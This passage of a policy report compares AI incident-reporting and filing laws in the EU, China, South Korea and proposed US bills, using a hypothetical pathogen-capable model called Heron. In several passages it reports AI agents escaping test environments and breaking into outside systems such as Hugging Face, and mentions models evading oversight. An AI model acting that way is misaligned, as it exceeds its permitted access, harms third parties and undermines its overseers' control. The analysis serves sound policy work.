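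The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The two-week notification rule supports this reading, because a developer must notify the Commission when it knows a model will cross the threshold, possibly months before release. The Commission's guidelines also treat everything a company builds from one large training run as the same model, so if a company already sells one version, the same duties would apply to an experimental version from that run.

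The testing exemption also has an exception, for testing "in real world conditions". The Act defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well, even if the agent breaks into a real company. Stanciuc mentions a more promising argument, that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would let the Commission focus on the company's earlier decision that its test environment was secure.

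The Commission's case looks strong for a model that a company already sells or is about to sell, but weak for one it never intends to release. The Act's preamble also indicates that the duties shouldn't apply to a model used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. If engineers use Heron to write code that runs the company's commercial services, officials could argue that this internal use is essential to those services. A developer that used Heron only for research might never have to send a model report.

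Companies and officials also disagree about which incidents count. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but Euractiv notes that it isn't entirely clear how serious an incident has to be. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act made that incident reportable but may not cover future ones. The Code's four categories all depend on harm, so a model's escape may not fit any of them if the model is caught before it does damage. Reports of such near misses could help a regulator find weak safeguards before anyone gets hurt.

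Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, its strongest powers may not suit the problem, because withdrawing a model from the market does little about one that isn't being sold there. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators clarify what else they can require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem.

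### China's registration before launch

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China required incident reporting for general-purpose AI. China's system is older than the EU's and has a different purpose. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that regulators take to include most chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and register with the CAC. A provider that later finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

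The process has no computing threshold, so it applies even to a small model behind a public chatbot. It does not apply to a model that its developer uses only internally, even if that model is the most powerful in the country.

TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in early 2024, sets out the assessment. The provider, or a firm it hires, tests the training data and the model's answers against set pass marks and submits the results.

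| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

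The last test stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse to discuss anything sensitive. The test's questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on the document, took effect in November 2025.

The tests cover 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or harming the country's image, and nine concern discrimination. The rest concern unfair business practices, violations of other people's rights (such as privacy), and unreliable answers in specialised fields such as medicine. None deals specifically with weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. TC260-003 advises providers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test for these risks. China's AI Safety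 Governance Framework discusses catastrophic risks at greater length, but it is voluntary.

Even if the CAC added weapons to the list, its pass marks would be far too low. A failure rate of one in 20 is embarrassing for a chatbot's owner when the questions are political, but dangerous when users want help with a pathogen, because they can keep asking until the model answers. Heron would probably pass, since it answers only a few of every hundred such requests.

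The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. A government can therefore process hundreds of pre-launch filings a year, at least when the tests are standardised and fairly cheap. These figures are little help in estimating how long it would take to review a detailed argument about catastrophic risk.

The process is formally a registration, but it works much like a permit because companies wait for the CAC before they launch. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models themselves by asking them large batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects.

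### South Korea's filing duty for the largest models

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). Korean officials described the country as the first to set legal safety duties for frontier AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). This is true only if the comparison excludes the EU and California, which both had rules in force by then.

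The Act's frontier duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, and a draft notice described by the law firm Baker Botts adds risk-based criteria that systems must also meet. Korean officials reportedly said at the launch that no existing model met all the conditions. If that is still the case, no developer currently has to submit anything to the ministry in charge under these duties.

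A developer that qualifies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea to do this for them. The law doesn't require anything as specific as the EU's justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said in a commentary that the Act gives little detail about what its obligations cover and whom they bind.

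The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate a suspected violation and order the developer to stop or correct it. Ignoring such an order can lead to a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year without fines in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. Companies asked the ministry to suspend the obligations as well. It refused but kept the pause on fines, according to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. Another IAPP commentary, on the draft decree, described the law's regulatory functions as "largely symbolic". That seems fair so far for frontier models, although the law gives the ministry a basis for further regulation once a model qualifies.

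### When the authority is silent or unconvinced

Suppose Heron's developer has submitted its documents in all three jurisdictions, and no official has replied by 12 July. Heron goes on sale in the EU and in South Korea, where the developer need not wait for an answer even if the ministry regards Heron as covered. In China, the developer can't safely launch a public chatbot based on Heron until the CAC has registered it. An official delay therefore costs the company money in China, but in the EU it leaves the public exposed to a risk that nobody in government has examined.

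If officials don't believe a developer's documents, the CAC can withhold registration, whereas the AI Office has to ask for more evidence and test the model before requiring changes or a withdrawal. The AI Office can move faster if the danger is urgent, but it still needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. An unconvincing justification might supply that evidence, because the developer has a duty to assess and reduce its risks, but no case has yet settled how weak the justification must be. The Korean ministry can investigate and issue an order, but the fine for disobeying it would be negligible for a frontier developer.

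Of the three, only China makes developers wait before release by default, and its tests barely cover catastrophic risk. The EU asks for by far the best account of that risk, but its officials have to read it, find any flaws and act on them while people are already using the model.

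## What would US federal law add?

No federal law in force requires a developer to file safety information about a frontier model. The US government gets some information, but only from companies that choose to provide it.

The federal government already gets some information from the voluntary pre-release testing that Executive Order 14409 set up in June. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a programme led by the National Security Agency to measure how good models are at cyberattacks. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a blog post, reports that officials went through the finished rules with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August, and describes the threshold for inclusion as classified. The government receives the model itself and can draw its own conclusions, but nothing obliges a company to explain its safeguards, report an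 incident or reveal how its engineers use the model internally.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 seems to give the government even less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it, promising technical safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the agreement is voluntary and leaves room for later legislation. The deadlines followed in December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to set up a safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

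None of those five commitments involves sending anything to the government, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. An auditor could find a serious flaw in Heron's safeguards and tell only the company that hired it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the companies' side of the bargain as "police yourselves". That is roughly what the administration intended, since the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

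The same administration had been much less relaxed on 12 June, when it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock takes no firm view on whether this was wise, but he objects that the problem apparently caught officials by surprise, and that they improvised with laws not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. He thinks Congress should have supplied something better.

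### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already published the Great American AI Act on 4 June as a discussion draft, a text meant to attract comments before formal introduction. Its 45 sections covered subjects as varied as AI lessons in schools and labour-market data. It would have required developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to licensed outside auditors, with CAISI in charge. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

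On 23 July the two sponsors introduced that part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. One of them, Scott Peters, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that he had supported the first draft so that they could develop a better bill.

The bill replaces CAISI as regulator with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It adds emergency orders and overrides fewer state laws than the draft. But it drops the draft's protection for whistleblowers, which Bullock had found too weak because it covered only employees who reported a breach of federal law. An engineer who saw Heron's developer hide an incident could use the bill's confidential reporting channel, but she would have to rely on other laws to keep her job.

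### Which companies the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts with the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations, and adds duties as a company gets bigger. It measures size by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each release; incident reports |
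| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration, internal-use summaries |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the best argument for looking at spending. It proposes regulating companies, as the law does with banks and insurers, because AI models change too quickly to be a stable target for regulation. For example, OpenAI's o1 improved largely by using more computing power on each question after training. The smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding, yet almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047.

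Even the amount of computing used in training is hard to measure, because lawmakers have to decide whether to count the computing that produced synthetic training data, or a failed run that engineers restarted halfway. Some dangers also aren't tied to any one model. For example, a company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems.

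Spending is easier to track, and a high threshold exempts small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past calendar year or plans to in the current one. They reject covering only models with proven dangerous capabilities, because that would give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities.

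A company could try to stay below a spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts have long experience with this tactic, and that so few firms work at the frontier that it would be obvious. The FRONTIER Act does count affiliates, but its definition mentions only control "through an intermediary", which read literally leaves out a subsidiary the company owns directly. The definition should cover direct control too. The harder objection is that dangerous models may one day be cheap enough for companies far below any spending threshold to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to it.

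The bill follows them only in part. It keeps the computing threshold as an entry condition, which the Under Secretary may raise but not lower. If better methods produced a dangerous model with too few operations to meet the threshold, its developer would not have to report on it, however much the company spent. The bill also keeps the revenue test, so a well-funded start-up with no sales would still avoid the heavier duties, as it does in California.

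### What Commerce would receive

Much of the FRONTIER Act copies the state laws, but the federal regulator would see considerably more than California does. A developer that redacts a published report would have to send the Under Secretary the full version. The Under Secretary would get Heron's pathogen results around the time of release, while California might never get them in confidence. The company could postpone publication if it released Heron only to selected customers, under confidentiality terms justified by security, but the Under Secretary would still get the report by the day of that release.

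Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers theft of model weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as loss of control, although the bill doesn't define that term. The report can be short, and the Under Secretary would have no power to subpoena documents or inspect the company afterwards.

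Every three months, large developers would also send a summary of the risks from internal use. They could use a different schedule only if the Under Secretary agreed, whereas California only requires them to notify the state. They would need a current registration to develop or operate a frontier model, while Illinois requires one only to operate it. The registration would name their main owners, and the Under Secretary could not refuse it on safety grounds.

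The bill also requires a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois, but it is unclear about whether officials get the full audit report. One clause gives them a redacted copy, while the general rule on redactions seems to entitle the Under Secretary to the unredacted report.

Most violations of these duties would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day. A company that sent its internal-use summary 30 days late could owe $30 million, thirty times California's maximum.

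The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would review them at least once a year. This could become the most important power in the bill, since an official who had read every company's filings could raise the minimum as the industry improved. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, states that frameworks must conform to these minimums. But the section that requires companies to write frameworks does not refer to the minimums, and the penalty is for violating that section. A company fined because its framework fell short of the minimums would argue in court that it had not violated the section.

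### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

For very large developers, the FRONTIER Act would add a verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The yearly audit doesn't judge the framework itself. The verifier would have to be federally licensed and independent of the AI industry. It would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report that within seven days.

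The verifier assesses whether safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This standard may be more permissive than it sounds. Suppose a verifier estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that Heron helps someone cause a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives a year. US agencies value a life at very roughly $13 million when they assess regulations, so the loss is about $13 billion a year. The developer of a model used across the economy could plausibly claim larger benefits than that, in which case Heron would pass. A verifier could give extra weight to the worst outcomes, but the bill doesn't require it. Estimates of both the probability and the benefits would also be largely guesswork.

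If the verifier finds the safeguards inadequate, it recommends corrections. The company then has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier has another seven to give its opinion of the plan. The Under Secretary must receive the results within 30 days of the original report. The bill penalises a company that skips these steps, but not one that completes them and does not follow the recommendations. Bullock had criticised the discussion draft for much the same omission. The new bill fixes it only for the most urgent cases, by requiring a verifier that believes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

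### Emergency orders

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. For example, suppose Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act, and on 8 September 2028 someone posts a reliable method for getting Heron to explain how to make its pathogen.

The Secretary serves a provisional order on 10 September, after making a preliminary judgment that the risk is imminent. Normally the company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this step if there is no time, but must then explain why in writing. The order might cover everything or only public access. Unless the order says otherwise, it also applies to modified copies of Heron and to later models trained substantially on Heron's outputs.

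The company has until 20 September to request an expedited hearing. If it makes the request on the last day, the Secretary has until 20 October to hold the hearing and decide. At the hearing, the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order expires after 45 days, on 25 October. To keep Heron suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and the facts behind it. A final order issued on 22 October would last 90 days, until 20 January 2029. Renewing it would require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

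No court could review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose its main product for six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. The federal district court in Washington could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

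This power to stop a model covers internal use, which EU officials may struggle to reach. But a company can release a model without approval, so the government has to notice any danger afterwards. Only licensed verifiers must refer a danger to the Secretary, and only very large developers must have a verifier. The Secretary doesn't have to act on a referral.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The improvised action against Fable 5 would be unlawful if such a risk was a substantial part of the reason for it. An administration could still try to give a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

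### A narrower bill on incidents

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed a simpler House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and their developers would have seven days to report certain events and discoveries. The bill has no provisions for frameworks, audits or emergency orders.

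The list of reportable events is much longer than in the FRONTIER Act. It includes a model trying to evade oversight, a credible attempt to steal weights, and a harm that the developer avoided only by luck. Developers must report a dangerous capability even before anything has gone wrong, which makes a large difference for Heron.

| Event | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
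| Internal use from April | Risk summary every three months | No routine report |
| Pathogen skill found in May | Full results at about the time of release in July | Report within seven days |
| Weights stolen in September | Report within 72 hours | Report within seven days |
| Patients injured in September | Report within 72 hours; law enforcement told within 24 | Report within seven days, or sooner if danger continues |

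So under the smaller bill, the government would learn the most alarming fact about Heron roughly two months earlier. The bill would also let the Secretary issue subpoenas and inspect records to check compliance, with penalties of up to $2 million a day.

In exchange, nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate that company. Officials could still use it to respond to or prevent a risk to public safety, though lawyers would no doubt argue about which actions count as prevention and which as regulation. These protections should encourage candour, but they would make the reports a poor basis for permit conditions.

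The bill also relies heavily on capability thresholds, so the warning from Ball and Ramakrishnan applies to it. A developer that wants to stay off the Secretary's list, or to have nothing to report, can test less.

### Should federal rules replace state ones?

Moran's bill would leave state reporting laws in force. The Obernolte and Trahan proposals would override (pre-empt) many of them, and this is the most disputed part of the package. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists the desire for uniform rules among the sponsors' main reasons for legislating.

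Bullock, who works at LawAI, thinks federal rules could be much better than the states', mainly because a federal agency could have rulemaking power, which lets it fill in the details of a statute. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and to follow accepted standards, but its law gives no agency express authority to define either term. Developers pay the auditors, so he expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. A federal agency could set rules on conflicts of interest and take away a bad auditor's licence. He says xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. New York can make rules, but he doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

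The benefits of a federal law would depend on the rules the Commerce Department wrote, and Bullock concedes that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. If the department wrote weak rules, pre-emption would stop the states from writing stronger ones. Bullock replies that the government will need experienced regulators if AI becomes a serious security threat, and it can't train them in a few months. That is a good argument for starting early, even if the first rules disappoint.

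He still opposed the June draft because it would have blocked for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. He expected courts to judge a state law by its practical effect. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because in effect it regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same logic, courts might strike down a state rule on children's chatbots if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models. He worried most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as the dangers became harder to deny. He judged the draft worse than no law, but said that replacing the three state safety laws with a strong federal equivalent would be a reasonable compromise.

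The FRONTIER Act comes close to that swap. It would override state rules on only three subjects, all tied to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target. States could still protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI and enforce general laws. Their attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue developers that broke the reporting rules.

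This answers most of Bullock's objection, but the new text also drops the three-year limit, so the pre-emption would be permanent. It would start as soon as the bill became law, whereas Commerce would have 180 days to set up its incident-reporting system and developers would have a year to publish frameworks. For up to six months, a developer might not be legally required to report a stolen model to anyone.

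The auditing clause also appears to bar states from requiring developers to obtain approval before releasing a model, if the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. The bill would not create a federal approval requirement in its place. The clause would also block the evaluators that California's AB 1 would place inside companies.

Americans for Responsible Innovation takes a similar middle position in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Some of the faults are easy to fix. For example, adding a sentence that delays pre-emption until the federal duties begin would close the reporting gap.

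### Where the bills stand

The House sent the FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, to its Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and the bill was still pending there in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The published text of Moran's bill dates from 23 June and leaves the bill number and committee blank. The Great American AI Act is still a discussion draft, so Congress can't vote on it in that form. These proposals have little time left, because any bill that hasn't become law when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

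## Should filing be compulsory?

Frontier developers publish a good deal about their models, and they published some of it before any law required them to. The case for making them file anyway rests on four claims:

- Developers hold information that governments need and can't get elsewhere.
- Competition discourages companies from volunteering it.
- Companies let voluntary promises lapse when keeping them becomes inconvenient.
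- Evidence gathered now will make later rules better.

Someone who accepts all four claims can support a filing duty while still quite unsure how dangerous AI is. They give much weaker support to requiring a permit or proof of safety, because either requirement could stop a company from releasing a harmless model.

### What only the developer can tell

Hugging Face detected a break-in and shut it down itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing, according to the broadcaster KQED. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

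So a victim can find out about an attack without the developer's help, but not how secure the test environment was, what the agents had been told to do, or whether anything similar had happened before. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists about a dozen such questions, most of which only OpenAI could answer. Governments therefore depend on developers mainly for explanations of incidents and for information about dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone, such as Heron's skill with pathogens.

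### Candour among competitors

A company that admits a problem faces questions that rivals avoid by staying silent. Arnold and Llerena expect this to continue for as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary. Requiring every developer to report would remove the disadvantage of disclosing first.

Events in the summer of 2026 only partly support this. Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its records, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, and disclosed the attacks by its models. Meta then disclosed a hack too. Google's model had carried out break-ins in May, but Google disclosed them only after The Wall Street Journal asked, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal that an agent had got into a government health statistics portal in June.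 Companies were most open after the subject was already in the news, when regulators had the least need for them to be.

Developers have also agreed to warn one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they use this agreement. Even if it works well, the warnings go to competitors, and governments have to find out some other way.

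OpenAI has said that the industry has no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour during training, testing or use, according to a Reuters report cited by PYMNTS. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports a suspicion that the company wanted to burden its rivals. The "great cost and delays" that OpenAI described came from tightening its security, and a duty to match that security might well hold back smaller rivals. A duty to file reports is unlikely to do so, since the Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that filing would take each company about 330 hours a year.

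### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually summarise a model's safety tests. In 2023, Google and other companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google also promised to be open about how it handled severe risks. Google told critics that the March release was experimental and that documentation would follow. It published a first card about three weeks after the release, and outside experts said the card lacked detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google denied this.

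The missing information was important. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes a later model card disclosing that the model had crossed Google's early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Google thought a version due within months might cut the cost of serious attacks to a tenth or less. People had been using the model for weeks by the time Google published this.

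Google was late but didn't refuse, and one release is little evidence about a whole industry. Still, the case shows how a voluntary promise can weaken without anyone openly breaking it. Google decided what counted as a release, and therefore when its promise applied. OpenAI did something similar the next month when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model wasn't at the frontier.

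SB 53 would have given Google less discretion. It requires developers to publish a report when they release a model, with an exception for access meant mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Google could have claimed that exception, but this would have been hard to defend for a model open to the general public.

A legal duty doesn't guarantee compliance either. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation closely resembles the complaint against Google, except that the Attorney General can now take OpenAI to court if it is right.

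### The evidence dilemma

The California Report, which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, borrows the term "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific review of AI safety. The dilemma is that governments have to decide about AI before they have much evidence. Early rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for proof, a sudden jump in capability could leave society unprepared or make harm impossible to prevent.

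Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that produce evidence, such as published safety information, access for outside researchers and reports of harmful events. They cite tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research, and oil companies, which documented climate risks internally while misrepresenting them in public. They caution that AI companies may not share those companies' motives. They also argue that evidence need not come from observed harm, since people can know that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without seeing one explode.

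In 2024, eight of California's members of Congress urged Governor Newsom to reject SB 1047, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Two years later, after the break-in at Hugging Face, a former OpenAI employee told the news site Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the incident. Neither claim is easy to check. Two of the eight members, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told the site they didn't regret opposing the bill.

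SB 53 shows the danger of acting early. Legislators had to guess in 2025 what a serious incident would look like, and the first major one, ten months after the bill became law, apparently fell outside their definition. Only the Legislature can change that definition. A bad filing rule does less damage than a bad permit rule because it takes up some staff time but doesn't keep any product off the market. It still takes time to correct, though, which is a good reason to let an agency amend the details.

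How well an evidence-gathering strategy works depends on what happens to the evidence. The incidents of summer 2026 prompted California's AB 1, but there is no sign that a compulsory filing revealed any of them. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict officials from passing on what they learn about internal use. A federal agency or a legislator drafting the next bill may never see that information.

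### What disclosure laws did in other industries

Other industries have had disclosure laws long enough for researchers to measure their effects. The effects have mostly been good, though usually smaller than the headline figures.

In 1986, two years after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories must estimate how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the results. Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals listed throughout that period fell by about 45%. Publicity probably caused part of the decline. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the firms whose share prices fell most when the figures first came out later cut their emissions by more than other firms in their industries.

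Part of the reported fall was not a real drop in pollution. A factory doesn't have to report a chemical if it uses less than a set amount, so a plant that drops just below the limit disappears from the figures even though it still pollutes. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this could explain as much as 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If the same were true nationally, the real fall would have been about 27%, and some of that would be due to other environmental laws. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' figures with readings from government air monitors and found that the readings didn't always confirm large reported drops.

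Drinking water provides cleaner evidence, because the law treated utilities differently according to size. A 1996 law required suppliers to produce a yearly report on contaminants and violations, and required the larger ones to mail it to their customers. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003 and estimated that the mailing requirement cut total violations at the larger utilities by 30% to 44%, and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%. Even here, they found in a 2009 paper with Katrina Jessoe, *Sampling Out*, some utilities gamed the rules by taking extra samples, which can dilute a bad result and so avoid a violation.

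New York State began collecting data on deaths after heart bypass surgery in 1989 and soon published the results for each hospital. By 1992 the death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, had fallen from 4.17% to 2.45%. But hospitals also reported how ill their patients were. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the recorded share with chronic lung disease had jumped from 6.9% to 17.4% in two years. Patients can't have become that much sicker so quickly, and recording them as sicker lowers the adjusted death rate even if the same number die.

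Peterson and colleagues got around this problem in 1998 by looking at unadjusted deaths among elderly patients, which hospitals couldn't alter by changing their records. Those deaths fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationwide, so some of the improvement was probably real, though some may have come from turning away the riskiest patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove and colleagues, 2003) found that publishing results in New York and Pennsylvania led to this kind of selection and to worse overall outcomes for sicker patients.

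In all three industries, the public could see the figures, and companies and hospitals had to worry about how investors, customers or patients would react. These cases are therefore better evidence for the release reports that California makes developers publish than for the confidential summaries they send to the state. AI developers also have more room than hospitals to game their results, since they largely choose the tests.

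### Could the courts do this instead?

Some opponents of AI regulation would rather rely on liability law, which lets people who have been harmed sue. Courts examine accidents that have already happened, so they don't have to imagine them in advance as legislatures do. Courts can also require more care than is usual in an industry. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same logic, a court could find an AI developer careless for skipping a cheap test that its competitors also skip.

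Liability works poorly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. Courts also need evidence, and Kierans and colleagues argue that secrecy about safety practices makes it hard to establish who is liable. They see documentation and liability as complementary. The Hugging Face case supports their argument. California's Attorney General announced an investigation after OpenAI identified itself as the source of the attack. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face might not have known whom to sue.

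### Is a filing compelled speech?

The US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California should worry supporters of filing duties. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a rule that required online businesses to write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked parts of a law that required social media companies to tell the Attorney General how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. The reports in the NetChoice case were confidential, so keeping AI filings secret wouldn't necessarily stop a court from blocking a filing requirement.

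But both laws concerned what users could say or see online. A report that Heron can guide a student towards a pathogen is closer to a report on a faulty brake. Since *Zauderer* in 1985, the Supreme Court has been more lenient about rules that make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. Companies have also filed accounts and accident reports with the government for generations.

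The legal risk is greatest when a law requires companies to state opinions. Incident dates and test results are facts, whereas a company's view on whether the remaining danger is acceptable is a judgment on a disputed subject. An American law that required companies to justify that view, as the EU does, would be easier to challenge in court than one that required only test results. But that justification is probably the most useful part of the EU's model report.

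### Would companies test less?

A company that must hand over its test results has a reason not to run the tests. Arnold and Llerena think this is a real danger wherever a law requires developers to report risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for them. SB 53's internal-use summaries have this weakness because they cover "any assessment" the developer has made, so a developer that made none would have nothing to summarise.

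Nobody seems to have measured how strong this effect is in AI. Developers have their own reasons to test, including fear of lawsuits and of embarrassment after release, but a law shouldn't rely on them. The simplest remedy is for the law to require certain tests. Reporting on a fixed schedule also helps, because it removes the temptation to rush an assessment before a launch.

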